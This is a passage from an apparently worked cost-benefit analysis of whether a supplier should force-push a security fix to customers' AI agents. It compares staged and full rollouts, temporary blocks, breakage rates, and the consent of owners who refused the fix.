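| Push to the first 300, then give up | $135,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $170,000 |

The last row shows the limits of staging. Stopping a bad rollout limits the breakage, but the remaining owners are no safer until a working fix arrives. If the supplier can't produce one, the staged push leads to as much harm as the reckless one.

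The attack may also be more likely in the first few days, because attackers can learn from the released fix where the flaw is. With these numbers, the staged push is still better than doing nothing unless more than about 85% of the month's risk falls within the delay, as it could with a flaw that attackers exploit within hours. The supplier might then shorten the delay, or use a temporary block to protect the agents still waiting.

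A block might even be better than the fix. Suppose the hosting companies can block the dangerous connections without a new channel, and the block prevents 80% of the expected losses but costs each of the 3,000 owners $5 in inconvenience. The remaining attacks would cost $30,000 and the inconvenience $15,000, for a total of $45,000. That is slightly less than the cost of the staged push with a three-day correction, so the push would fail the condition that no gentler means will do.

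The result depends heavily on the breakage rate. Pushing to everyone at once beats doing nothing as long as fewer than about 0.87% of agents fail. Without breakage estimates for AI agents, a supplier can't tell whether a given fix will stay below that rate.

Averages also hide how different the risks are. Leaving the agents alone will most likely cost nothing, with a small chance of a $3 million loss, whereas pushing the fix to everyone at once will almost certainly break some agents. A cautious person might accept 30 broken agents to avoid the larger loss. But one of the 30 could belong to the care service, where $5,000 may be far too low an estimate of the damage.

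If the supplier creates a new channel to push the fix, the 7,000 owners who installed it promptly bear $14,000 of the $20,000 hijacking risk, even though they gain nothing from the push in this calculation.

The calculation leaves out consent. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 owners read about the fix and refused it, while the other 2,700 never noticed it. The calculation treats both groups alike, although the supplier could presume permission only from the 2,700. It also counts a dollar lost by an owner the same as a dollar lost by the owner's customer. If all the losses from an attack fell on the owners, the staged push would still cost less in total, but preventing harm to others would no longer justify imposing it on the 300 who refused.
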